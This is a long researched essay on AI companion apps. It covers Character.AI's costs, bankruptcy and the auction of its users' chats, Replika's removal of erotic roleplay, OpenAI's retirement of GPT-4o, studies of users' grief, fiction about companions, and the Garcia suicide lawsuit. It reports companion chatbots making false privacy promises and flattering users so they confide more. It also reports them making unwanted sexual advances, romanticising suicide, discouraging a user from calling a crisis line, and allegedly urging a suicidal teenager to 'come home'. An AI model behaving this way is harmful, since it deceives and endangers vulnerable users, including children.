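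Long use makes this worse. An advertisement that appears when someone opens the app earns the same whether the chat lasts five minutes or two hours, while every extra reply costs money to generate. More advertisements during the chat help only if each one earns more than the replies leading up to it cost. A social network has less of this problem because it can show one old photograph to a million people for almost nothing, while a companion has to write each person a new answer. Some of Character.AI's computing may have gone into training models, so an extra hour of chat may have cost less than the average cost per hour suggests. But if the whole computing bill rose and fell with use, the company would have had to cut average use from 120 minutes a day to about 90, without losing revenue, just to cover that bill.

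Most users cost the company more the longer they talked, but for most of its life investors made up the difference. Koebler reports that they valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, after a funding round of $150 million. In January 2024, according to Rijo, subscriptions were bringing in about $0.6 million a month. Investors were evidently paying for the chance that so much attention would one day be profitable, and long conversations were the best evidence the company could offer them. Investment is therefore a fourth incentive alongside subscriptions, extras and advertising, and it can reward engagement years before customers do. By 2026 the investment had ended abruptly, because lawsuits, including those over the deaths of young users, and regulators' investigations had frightened investors off.

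Other companies may do better. According to PYMNTS, companion apps brought in $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times what they did three years earlier. A firm with a smaller model or fewer free users could profit from the same affection.

### The sale of the conversations

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its rescue or sale. In a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny, the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". A year earlier, Disney had ordered the company to stop using Disney characters. Disney now offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology, but did not want the app, so Character.AI needed another buyer to keep the app running.

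Whoever bought the app would also want its records. Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the court about those records. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) lists some of the conditions they wanted any buyer to meet, including effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers, and a ban on training models on the chats beyond what users had agreed to. Their use in training is much of what makes the records valuable to a company that trains its models as Chai does.

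The characters themselves had reassured users about privacy. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office quoted one such answer when it asked for an independent privacy expert. A user had asked whether their conversations would be shared, and the chatbot replied, "Not without your explicit permission." The office called the company's actual privacy policy "ambiguous" and thought it allowed the sale of at least some chat histories. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a "therapist" character giving a similar promise to testers from two consumer groups. The characters have no power to keep these promises. Their answers are sycophantic in a way that has a commercial effect, because a worried user hopes to hear that nobody else will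 read the chat, and hearing it makes them more likely to confide.

Judge Brendan Shannon approved the rules for the auction on 4 November. Ten days later Character.AI chose an opening bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that the bidder's owners had registered it the day before, and that Character.AI had asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. The proposed contract did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections.

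On 23 November a larger group of 42 attorneys general objected to the planned sale, which covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They argued that Character.AI had told customers it would not sell their personal information. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) adds that the buyer could ignore requests to delete data, and could pass the chats to another owner without telling the users or the court. The records included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, along with risk scores the company had given users it flagged. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), North Carolina's attorney general said the court had ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale.

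The company announced on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid it valued at over $32 million in cash and other benefits. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash and names an investment fund, Octave Fund I LLC, as the backer. The cash comes to about two dollars for each monthly user, or less than five months' revenue at August's rate. Disney won its licence for $20 million.

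The company also denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts and characters, and that no accounts belonging to users under 18 would move. This answers part of the states' objection, but it would not cover a child who gave a false age when signing up, or necessarily the chats that a 19-year-old had at 16. Judge Shannon is due to hear the case on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company hopes to complete both sales at the end of the month.

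The dispute is hard to settle because deleting the chat histories would protect users' secrets but also erase their companions' memory of them. The states see the histories as confidential records that a stranger is about to acquire, while someone who has talked to the same character every night for two years also sees them as that character's memory.

### Had anyone imagined a bankrupt companion?

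Ted Chiang anticipated part of the commercial problem in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010). A company called Blue Gamma sells digital creatures that learn from their owners, and it depends on continuing income from the software that feeds them. Many customers tire of the work and suspend their creatures. The few who remain devoted don't bring in enough money, and the company closes. Chiang understood that people can love a product without generating enough revenue to sustain it, and his story gets this cause of failure right. But Blue Gamma has too few committed users, whereas Character.AI had millions who talked for hours without paying. Blue Gamma also leaves its customers a free version of the feeding software, and none of its creditors tries to sell what the creatures have heard.

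*Blade Runner 2049* comes closer to the problem of the records. When K goes on the run, Joi asks him to delete her from the console in his flat, because anyone searching it could get at her memories. He hesitates because the only remaining copy would be in her handheld projector, and she would be gone if anything happened to it. She accepts the risk, K deletes the console copy, and an employee of the Wallace Corporation later crushes the projector under her boot. The film shows the danger of a companion that remembers everything, and what can be lost by making it forget. But K's pursuers have to hunt for evidence in a particular case, whereas a buyer of Character.AI would receive records on millions of people as part of an ordinary purchase.

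## What happened when Replika removed erotic roleplay, and had any story foreseen it?

In early February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed its companions' ability to engage in erotic roleplay (ERP), or sexual conversation in character, without warning. Many customers reacted as though a partner had died or left them, and seven weeks later Luka let existing customers have the old version back. Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) had already shown people struggling to keep artificial companions that a company no longer supported, though his characters lose something different.

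### How Luka sold romance

Replika had about 2 million users at the time, 250,000 of them paying. Tong reports in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* that the subscription that unlocked romance cost $69.99 a year. An extract on Longreads describes a Norwegian woman in her fifties who married her companion, Max, by changing his status in the app from "boyfriend" to "husband" and buying a wedding ring in its store.

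Late in 2022 Luka ran social media advertisements that used popular memes to promise "NSFW [not safe for work] pics" and "hot roleplay". A company representative told PC Gamer, for its article *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*, that a single poorly made advertisement about romance had run for less than two weeks. The article's writer had seen the campaign and thought this understated it.

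Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company put more emphasis on sexual content once it realised this could increase subscriptions. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, denied luring anyone with promises of sex. She said the company had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures alongside an experiment in sending users "hot selfies", which she did not consider sexual because the avatars were not fully naked. Rodichev was running another chatbot company by then, so he had an interest in the matter, but the advertisements fit his account better than hers.

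Some customers disliked Replika's sexual content before Luka removed it. In January 2023 Vice reported that Replika was making unwanted advances, and PC Gamer quotes a reviewer who wrote, "My AI sexually harassed me." *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) studies complaints like these in Google Play reviews. A chatbot that stopped when asked would have resolved most of them.

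### The removal and the reversal

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data. It cited press reports that the app let "minors and emotionally fragile people" see sexually inappropriate content. Users needed only a name, an email address and a gender to open an account, so nothing kept children out. The Garante gave Luka until 23 February to comply and threatened a fine of up to €20 million.

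At about the same time, users in many countries found their companions refusing erotic roleplay. Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, had created a pink-haired companion called Lily Rose during the pandemic and married her in the app. When he tried to start a sexual scene, she now rebuffed him. Replika's new stock reply was "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Other users got blunt replies telling them to change the subject, and some said their companions no longer seemed to remember who they were. The Decoder reports complaints that the filter also blocked non-erotic affectionate messages.

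Luka had not announced the change. Kuyda's previous post on the Reddit forum had described only upcoming technical improvements. About a week later, the administrator of a Facebook group for users said Luka had confirmed that erotic chat was over. "It's like losing a best friend," one user replied, according to Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'*. The Reddit forum's moderators posted links to suicide hotlines.

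In an interview with Vice on 17 February, Kuyda said Replika's purpose had always been platonic companionship and self-reflection. She said it was hard to make unfiltered models safe for everyone. She told Tong she meant to draw the line at "PG-13 romance", and that users had found their own ways to have conversations Luka had never built Replika for. That account is hard to reconcile with the advertisements.

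On Friday 24 March she reversed the decision for anyone who had signed up before 1 February, letting them switch back to the earlier version. Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023) quotes her Facebook post saying the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Newer customers would not get ERP, and Luka would instead work with psychologists and relationship experts on a separate app for romance.

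Butterworth switched Lily Rose back at three the next morning, when his cats woke him. He was delighted, but he soon worried that the developers would forget her as an obsolete model.

That Saturday, Kuyda said a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched. The figure is weak evidence of how many people had minded the removal, because it dates from a day after the announcement and the eligible users may have included many who had never tried ERP or had already left.

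The Italian case took much longer to resolve. The authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and the app was still banned in Italy in September 2026, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

### Did the Italian order cause the removal?

Kuyda said that the order did not cause the removal. She told reporters that Luka had been working on the filter long before the order, and that investors had not pressed for it either. Others have treated the order as the cause. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists the removal among changes that companies made under outside legal or regulatory pressure, but it bases that classification on company announcements and news coverage, so it adds no independent evidence.

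The main argument for connecting the removal to Italy's order is the timing. Luka also had good reason to worry, because other European countries could have taken up the case under the EU's data protection law. But the order applied only to Italy, and much of the authority's complaint concerned children. Luka could have blocked Italian users or checked ages without changing Lily Rose in Denver. A filter for every user also probably took more than a day or two to build.

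In March, Luka restored the old version to people who had joined before 1 February, the day before the order. The cut-off might mean that the change began on that date, or Luka might have picked the first of the month for convenience.

Both accounts could be partly true. Luka may have planned a filter for its own reasons and then released it early and without explanation because of the order. Only the company's internal records could confirm this.

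### A companion that is no longer the same one

Lily Rose still had her name, pink hair and face tattoo after the update, but Butterworth called her "a shell of her former self". Another user, Andrew McCarroll, told Tong, "The person I knew is gone." *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), a working paper by Julian De Freitas's team at Harvard Business School, calls this identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. When an update removes a feature from other products, users may complain about the loss, but they don't usually feel that the product itself has been replaced.

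*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) proposes that people judge whether a changed companion is still the same one by how it looks and sounds, how it usually behaves, and what it has been to them, including shared memories and habits. According to the theory, people give these unequal weight, so losing one important habit can matter more than keeping the same face and voice. The theory mainly concerns robots but draws on research into chatbots. It would explain Butterworth's reaction, though Ru acknowledges that no experiment has tested the whole theory.

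*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* surveyed 120 Replika users, asking them to imagine losing various things for ever. Kuyda helped recruit them through Replika's own online communities. Expected mourning was 64 on a hundred-point scale for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing their Replika. Expected mourning therefore set the companion apart more clearly than expected disappointment did, at least among these committed users.

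A second experiment tested whether an update could produce such feelings. The researchers randomly assigned 320 companion app users to imagine different updates. Some read that their companion was unchanged, and others that it had become cold and rejected them. Half of each group also read that the company would let them go back to the old version.

| Imagined update | Expected mourning, no way back | Expected mourning, old version available |
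|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to go back reduced mourning over a cold companion but did not eliminate it. When nothing had changed, the option slightly increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. If real users respond similarly, Luka's restoration in March would have helped, but it would have been kinder not to change the companions at all.

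The team based another experiment on the film *Her*. It asked 302 users to imagine that their companion had stayed the same, had become better at understanding language, or had gained the ability to talk to more than 8,000 other people at once and love more than 600 of them. People rated both new versions as technical improvements. Expected mourning was 14 with no change, 21 with better language understanding and 40 with the companion that loved hundreds of others. A company could therefore release a technical improvement and still leave its customers grieving.

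These experiments measure what people expect to feel, however, and people may be poor judges of that.

### What the forum posts can show

To see what users felt after the real update, the team collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to classify their tone. Negative posts rose abruptly, from about 23 a day before 3 February to 141 a day afterwards, while positive posts rose from about 24 to 60. There was no comparable shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update.

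Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of all posts. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Two of the researchers then read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika and 40 to losing the Replika altogether. The software's labels therefore overstate the grief, but the researchers still found a lot of it when they checked by hand. Some of the posts labelled "joyful" were jokes about the companions' erratic behaviour or tips for getting round the filter.

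Kenneth Hanson and Hannah Bolthouse did a qualitative study of the reaction on Reddit. The title of their 2024 paper quotes the complaint that removing ERP from Replika was like removing guns or cars from the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. That sounds more like the complaint of an angry customer than of a bereaved partner, though many users seem to have been both. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* draws on their work to report that free users, who had never had access to ERP, also said their Replikas' personalities had changed, so the loss was not only about sex. Luka was moving to a new language model at about the same time, which may account for some of the changes.

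The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes what appears to be Hanson and Bolthouse's study as finding grief, anger, distress and a sense of loss, and likens these reactions to withdrawal from an addiction. But people can grieve without having been addicted, as they do when a dog dies. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a newer review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. That review found that people can form meaningful bonds with them, but that the studies did not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

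Forum posts are good evidence that some people were badly hurt, and of when and why, but they can't show how many. The 12,793 posts came from 3,784 people, who would have made up 1.5 per cent of Replika's paying customers even if all of them had been subscribers. People who didn't mind the update had little reason to write about it, while someone in despair might post several times a day.

A rise in negative posts doesn't prove that individual users became less happy. The number of posts a day quadrupled, so some of the rise may come from angry people who had seldom posted before. Following the same people over time would have separated these two explanations, but researchers can't recruit most people in advance for a study of an unannounced event. The posts also can't be used to diagnose anyone, since somebody who writes "I can't cope" may be in danger or may be exasperated.

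### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, with petitions and personal testimonies. OpenAI soon brought the model back for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the movement. Some of the 1,482 posts it analysed expressed grief like that for a dead friend, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*.

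The reprieve was temporary. The Guardian reports that in January 2026 OpenAI announced it would permanently retire GPT-4o on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day, giving users two weeks to prepare. Some moved their companions' memories and quirks to other companies' models, such as Anthropic's Claude, but said that nothing compared to the original. A clinician's essay, *Abrupt Termination*, quotes a woman who could not eat or sleep: "I am grieving because someone I love is being taken away."

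The published version of De Freitas's study compares the two cases. Boles reports that it covers 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each update.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

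The starting figure for Replika depends on how researchers select and classify posts. The working paper's daily averages imply a considerably smaller rise, from about 25 to 38 per cent.

OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a general assistant, and the August update to GPT-5 did not remove a sexual feature, yet users again wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". This makes it less likely that Replika users were upset simply because they had lost erotic roleplay or because the app was sold as a companion. Poor performance was not the only problem with GPT-5. It was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor, so some people were probably mourning the flattery that OpenAI had been trying to reduce.

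Some public mourning is partly performance. Less than two weeks before GPT-5 appeared, people in San Francisco held a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had withdrawn. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, it ended with a "necromantic resurrection ritual". The eulogies may still have been sincere. One speaker wondered whether their whole self was "downstream" of listening to the model.

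### How close did Ted Chiang come?

In *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, trains digital creatures called digients for the company Blue Gamma, and Derek Brooks designs their bodies. When the company closes, Ana keeps a digient named Jax, and Derek keeps two, Marco and Polo. Ana and Derek spend years raising their digients, much as people raise children.

The digients live in a virtual world called Data Earth. When a newer world, Real Space, replaces it, most people move there, but the digients' software won't run on it. The remaining owners set up a private copy of Data Earth, where the digients have almost nobody to meet. The owners can't afford to convert the software for Real Space, so they organise to raise the money.

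A company called Binary Desire then offers to pay if it can copy the digients, adjust what the copies find rewarding, and sell them as sexual partners who will love their buyers. Ana is horrified. Marco wants to make the decision himself, and Derek eventually accepts on his behalf, partly so that Ana won't have to take a job that would require her to use a drug to bond with other digients.

| In Chiang's story | What happened to real companions | Verdict |
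|---|---|---|
| The maker closes because too few customers keep paying | The companion robot Moxie lost its maker after a funding round collapsed, but Luka stayed in business | Mechanism match for Moxie, none for Replika |
| A newer platform leaves the companions behind | OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 | Mechanism match in part |
| Owners organise to save their companions | Users of Replika and GPT-4o protested and petitioned | Theme match |
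| A company offers money for sexual versions | Luka sold sexual features, then removed them | Mechanism match for the motive, but the events run the other way |
| Owners decide whether anyone may alter their companions | Luka altered every companion at once | No match |
| No regulator intervenes | Italy ordered Luka to stop processing data | No match |

Embodied made Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten. When the company wound down, it released OpenMoxie, software intended to let a community keep the robot's basic functions going. Blue Gamma does much the same for its customers when it closes in the story. But Do and colleagues found that only three of eleven withdrawals of a companion came with any practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

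The match with GPT-4o is less exact. Chiang's owners have their digients stored intact, but nowhere suitable to run them. GPT-4o's users could keep their conversations and move them elsewhere, but OpenAI kept the model that had produced the replies. Users could petition the company, but they could not run a private copy, as Ana does.

This difference in ownership matters most for Replika. Chiang's characters can refuse Binary Desire, and they spend much of the story arguing about whether they should. Butterworth had no such choice, because Luka could change the software Lily Rose depended on without asking him. A reader of Chiang in 2010 would have learned to worry about a company losing interest in a companion, but less about a company that keeps running it and changes its behavior.

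Two older stories cover some of what Chiang leaves out. One is Tanith Lee's *The Silver Metal Lover* (1981), in which the manufacturer recalls its lifelike robots amid public hostility, and a girl called Jane loses the one she loves. Lee saw that outside pressure could make a company take back a companion, although people in the novel fear for their jobs, not for the users.

In Ira Levin's *The Stepford Wives* (1972), Joanna's outspoken friend Bobbie returns from a weekend away with her husband as a cheerful housewife who cares only about cleaning. She has the same face, but Joanna sees that her friend is gone. The scene describes identity discontinuity very well, fifty years before the Replika update. But it resembles the update only in theme, because the husbands replace their wives to make them more compliant, whereas Luka made its companions refuse erotic roleplay.

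In a post quoted by PC Gamer, one Replika user called the removal of erotic roleplay the film *Her* "with a different ending", in which the company deletes Samantha. The user had to invent this ending, because in the film she leaves of her own accord.

### The power to change a companion

Luka hurt Butterworth by changing every Replika overnight. The ability to make such changes would also let a company stop a companion from encouraging a user's suicide or making sexual advances to a child. OpenAI used it in April 2025 to withdraw an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o within days. If users could veto every change, some would keep a companion that was harming them, and those users might be the least able to recognize the harm.

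Do and colleagues collected 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which companies changed or ended companions that people were already using. In 15 of them, the reason was safety or compliance with rules. Not all of these protected users, since the category includes copyright claims and app-store policies. Another 11 had commercial or organisational reasons, and 5 came from ordinary product development. (One case had two reasons.)

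The researchers then examined 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments related to 19 of the cases. They compared each forum with its earlier trend and with three unrelated forums. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10 per cent immediately after a change, and the odds of suicidal language rose by 11.5 per cent. The second estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Software classified the posts, and it may have misclassified some talk of a chatbot's "death" as suicidal language.

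When a company removed or severely restricted something that sustained the relationship, the odds of suicidal language rose by about 46 per cent more than after other changes, with a plausible range from 10 to 91 per cent. Loneliness rose more when the company gave users no practical help with the transition. These are rough estimates from only 19 cases, and the researchers had mostly chosen changes that users were known to have disliked. Still, the results suggest that companies can make a necessary change less painful.

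Luka could have explained the filter beforehand, kept affectionate conversation working, or checked users' ages so that adults could keep ERP. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced people's sense of loss when an AI interaction ended, especially among those who were more attached. Letting users return to the old version is harder when that version is dangerous, because a company can't protect a suicidal user from a companion that encourages suicide if he can restore it.

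According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), the problem is worse because a relationship with a companion has no natural end and a company can end it at any time. Someone may therefore spend years with a companion without preparing to lose it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that new rules to protect vulnerable people will bring more such endings, and reports that no platform had yet designed a way to end a relationship.

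Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 banned AI services which "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion features that day. ByteDance's Doubao also ended its companion features, but gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app before deleting them.

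One Doubao user, a woman surnamed Chen, had built a character from her ex-boyfriend's personality and recordings of his voice. She and the character exchanged more than 35,000 messages. The conversations became addictive and made her cling to the past, which is the kind of harm the rule was meant to prevent. When the shutdown came, she was overwhelmed with grief. She moved her data to the sister app and paid another company for a new copy of him. She told Sixth Tone that if Doubao reopened the feature, she would be "very willing to pay".

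## Which users and harms did fiction miss?

The usual owner of a made-to-please companion in fiction is a lonely man who lives with one robot or android, though there are many exceptions. In 21 well-known works from "The Sandman" to *Companion*, the companion belongs to a man in ten, a woman in five and a girl in three, and the other three involve groups of people. Another selection would change the count. Samantha, in *Her*, is the only one of these companions with neither a body nor a face, whereas real companions exist as text and voices on a phone, sometimes with a drawn figure. Their users also include many more women and teenagers than the usual story would suggest.

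### Who the users are

In a survey of American adults published in 2025 by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, 31 per cent of young men and 23 per cent of young women said they had chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner. If there are equal numbers of young men and women, women make up more than two-fifths of the young adults who have done so.

Companion apps can also have so many users that even a rare harm affects many people. Character.AI's chief executive put its monthly users at about 12 million in October 2026, while Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general cited more than 20 million. If a companion seriously harmed one user in 100,000, it would harm 120 of those 12 million. A story about one owner can show such a harm, but not whether it is typical or very rare.

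Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families about technology, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 for its report *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It found that 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once, and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. About a third of those who had used one found talking to it at least as satisfying as talking to friends, though 80 per cent spent more time with their friends.

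Under the survey's definition, teenagers could count ChatGPT as a companion if they used it for personal conversation, which helps to explain the 72 per cent. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American teenagers that autumn, 59 per cent said they used ChatGPT and 9 per cent Character.AI, while 12 per cent had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Most teenagers have therefore tried something like a companion, but far fewer rely on one. There are roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, so the 9 per cent who use Character.AI amount to about 1.9 million people. That is close to the 2.1 million minors' accounts covered by the planned sale of Character.AI, although some people have several accounts and others lie about their age.

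Many people become attached to a general assistant they began using for something else. Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analysed 1,506 popular posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. About 10 per cent of the posts described a relationship that began unintentionally, often during practical work, and 6.5 per cent described deliberately looking for a companion. These figures are only a rough guide, because most posts left out how the relationship began.

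Fiction did foresee that people would fall in love with machines that weren't sold as lovers. Samantha is sold as an operating system, and Helen O'Loy and Asimov's Tony are household robots.

None of the 21 works includes a companion written by a stranger, whereas people on Character.AI can talk to characters written by other users. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls finding many characters on the platform devoted to suicide. Some were described as experts in suicide prevention but drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. One acted offended when the reporters said they wanted human help, and discouraged them from contacting a crisis line. A parent who had checked only what the company designed would have learned little about these characters.

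### Gloria, Josie and Cady

Fiction about artificial companions included children by 1940, when Asimov published "Robbie", about eight-year-old Gloria Weston and her mute robot nursemaid. Gloria's mother thinks she should play with other children, so her parents send Robbie away and buy her a dog. Gloria pines for Robbie and insists that he was a person and her friend. In Tanith Lee's *The Silver Metal Lover*, a sixteen-year-old girl falls in love with a robot.

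Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021) is narrated by Klara, a solar-powered "Artificial Friend" sold in a shop. Josie, a sick girl of about fourteen, chooses her, and Josie's mother pays. Josie studies at home with tutors on a screen and meets other children at gatherings that adults arrange, so the adults have left her short of the company that Klara provides. The mother, who has already lost one daughter, also intends Klara to take Josie's place if Josie dies.

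Ishiguro's most unusual correct prediction is that the attachment fades. Josie recovers, makes friends, needs Klara less and leaves for college, and Klara ends up in a scrapyard. Zhang and Zhao found in their survey of Character.AI users that many real users also lose interest. But Klara does Josie no harm, and the manufacturer plays almost no part after the sale. Nobody adjusts Klara to make Josie spend more time with her. The novel is a theme match for a child's affection for a bought companion and for how that affection fades.

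Gerard Johnstone's film *M3GAN* (2022) comes closer to the cause. After her parents die in a car crash, Cady goes to live with her aunt Gemma, a toy designer who has little idea how to look after a child. Gemma gives her a prototype doll that learns from every conversation. The doll reminds Cady to wash her hands, tells her stories and comforts her, which leaves Gemma free to work. A therapist warns that Cady may become too attached. When Gemma takes the doll away, Cady becomes violent.

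The toy company sees Cady's attachment to the doll as proof that it will sell, and rushes it to market. During a demonstration for executives, Cady breaks down over her parents' deaths, and the executives are moved and impressed when the doll consoles her. The film partly matches how companion apps work, because the machine learns how to comfort a grieving child and the company profits from her attachment. The harm is less realistic. Gemma has told the doll to protect Cady from physical and emotional harm, and it does so by killing a neighbour's dog and then several people. Like Asimov's Herbie, it applies a protective rule too literally. No one trains it to keep Cady talking, and the people in danger are mostly those around her.

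Both companions have bodies, which makes them much harder for adults to overlook than a companion on a phone. Josie's mother talks to Klara, and Gemma can watch what the doll does with Cady and eventually fight it.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023 and died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued on 22 October 2024. Her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), named the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. (Google had agreed a $2.7 billion deal that August to license the company's model and rehire the founders.)

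The fullest court account of Garcia's allegations is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. At that stage of the case, the judge had to assume that her factual allegations were true, so the account is not a finding about what happened.

According to Garcia, her son talked to many characters, including a teacher and a supposedly licensed therapist, but mostly to ones based on the television series *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one character and felt he had fallen in love with her. When he told the character that he was meaningless in the real world, she asked him to stay faithful to her and take no interest in other women. He paid for a subscription, withdrew from his family, left his basketball team and did worse at school. A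 therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In his last conversation, he told the character that he would come home to her, and she asked him to.

A model continuing a love story is likely to have its character ask an absent lover to come home, whether or not it has detected that the user is in danger. If that is what happened, the software caused harm by staying in role with a child, without rebellion or malice. Neither *Klara and the Sun* nor *M3GAN* would have prepared a parent for that kind of harm.

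Garcia alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human, targeted minors without adequate safeguards and used their conversations for training. She also alleged that a safer design was feasible at little or no extra cost. Her legal claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The app was rated suitable for ages 12 and up until August 2024.

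The company replied that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all her claims. It compared talking to its characters with talking to characters in video games, which US courts treat as protected expression. It also cited its users' right to receive speech. AEI, a think tank, quotes the company's argument that courts had consistently dismissed suits blaming media companies for harmful speech, even when a minor had died by suicide. Its lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to the Free Speech Center.

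In a ruling signed on 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. In her view, the company had listed things that chatbots resemble without explaining the resemblance. She cited a Supreme Court justice who doubted whether a person makes an expressive choice when a language model determines what a platform removes.

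Conway also ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as missing age checks or characters that imitate human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Design and expression are hard to separate in a companion, because training a character to be affectionate is a design decision whose only visible result is what the character says. Conway let most of the case proceed, including a claim that Google had aided the company, and dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Garcia had already agreed to drop Alphabet.

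Free-speech advocates objected to Conway's ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says the ruling is wrong. Her wording left the company free to raise its First Amendment argument again with more evidence, but the case ended before it did.

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* adds that the defendants settled four other cases, brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. These included *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), filed in Texas on 9 December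 2024. According to Legal Newsline, few details of the Garcia settlement became public. Law360 still described it as pending in late February, when lawyers were disputing their fees.

Garcia's case settled before a jury heard it, so no court decided whether the app caused her son's death, whether its design was defective, what Google knew, or whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. The settlement doesn't resolve those questions, because companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones.

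Other lawsuits may answer some of these questions. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI alleges an "ill-planned, uncontrolled experiment" on children and other residents, as quoted by Phillips in *The Ticker Tape*. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at sixteen, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and California followed on 16 November.

Such cases are hard to judge partly because so many people in distress now talk to chatbots. JURIST reports that, according to OpenAI in October 2025, about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, or 0.15 per cent, discuss suicide. Some of those people would come to harm whatever the chatbot said, and it may have helped others. The figure shows how often a chatbot's reply could matter, but it doesn't measure how many replies make things worse.

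### Protections for minors

Character.AI restricted teenagers' chats before the settlement. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that Character.AI limited teenagers to two hours of chat in October 2025, the month before it ended their open-ended chats.

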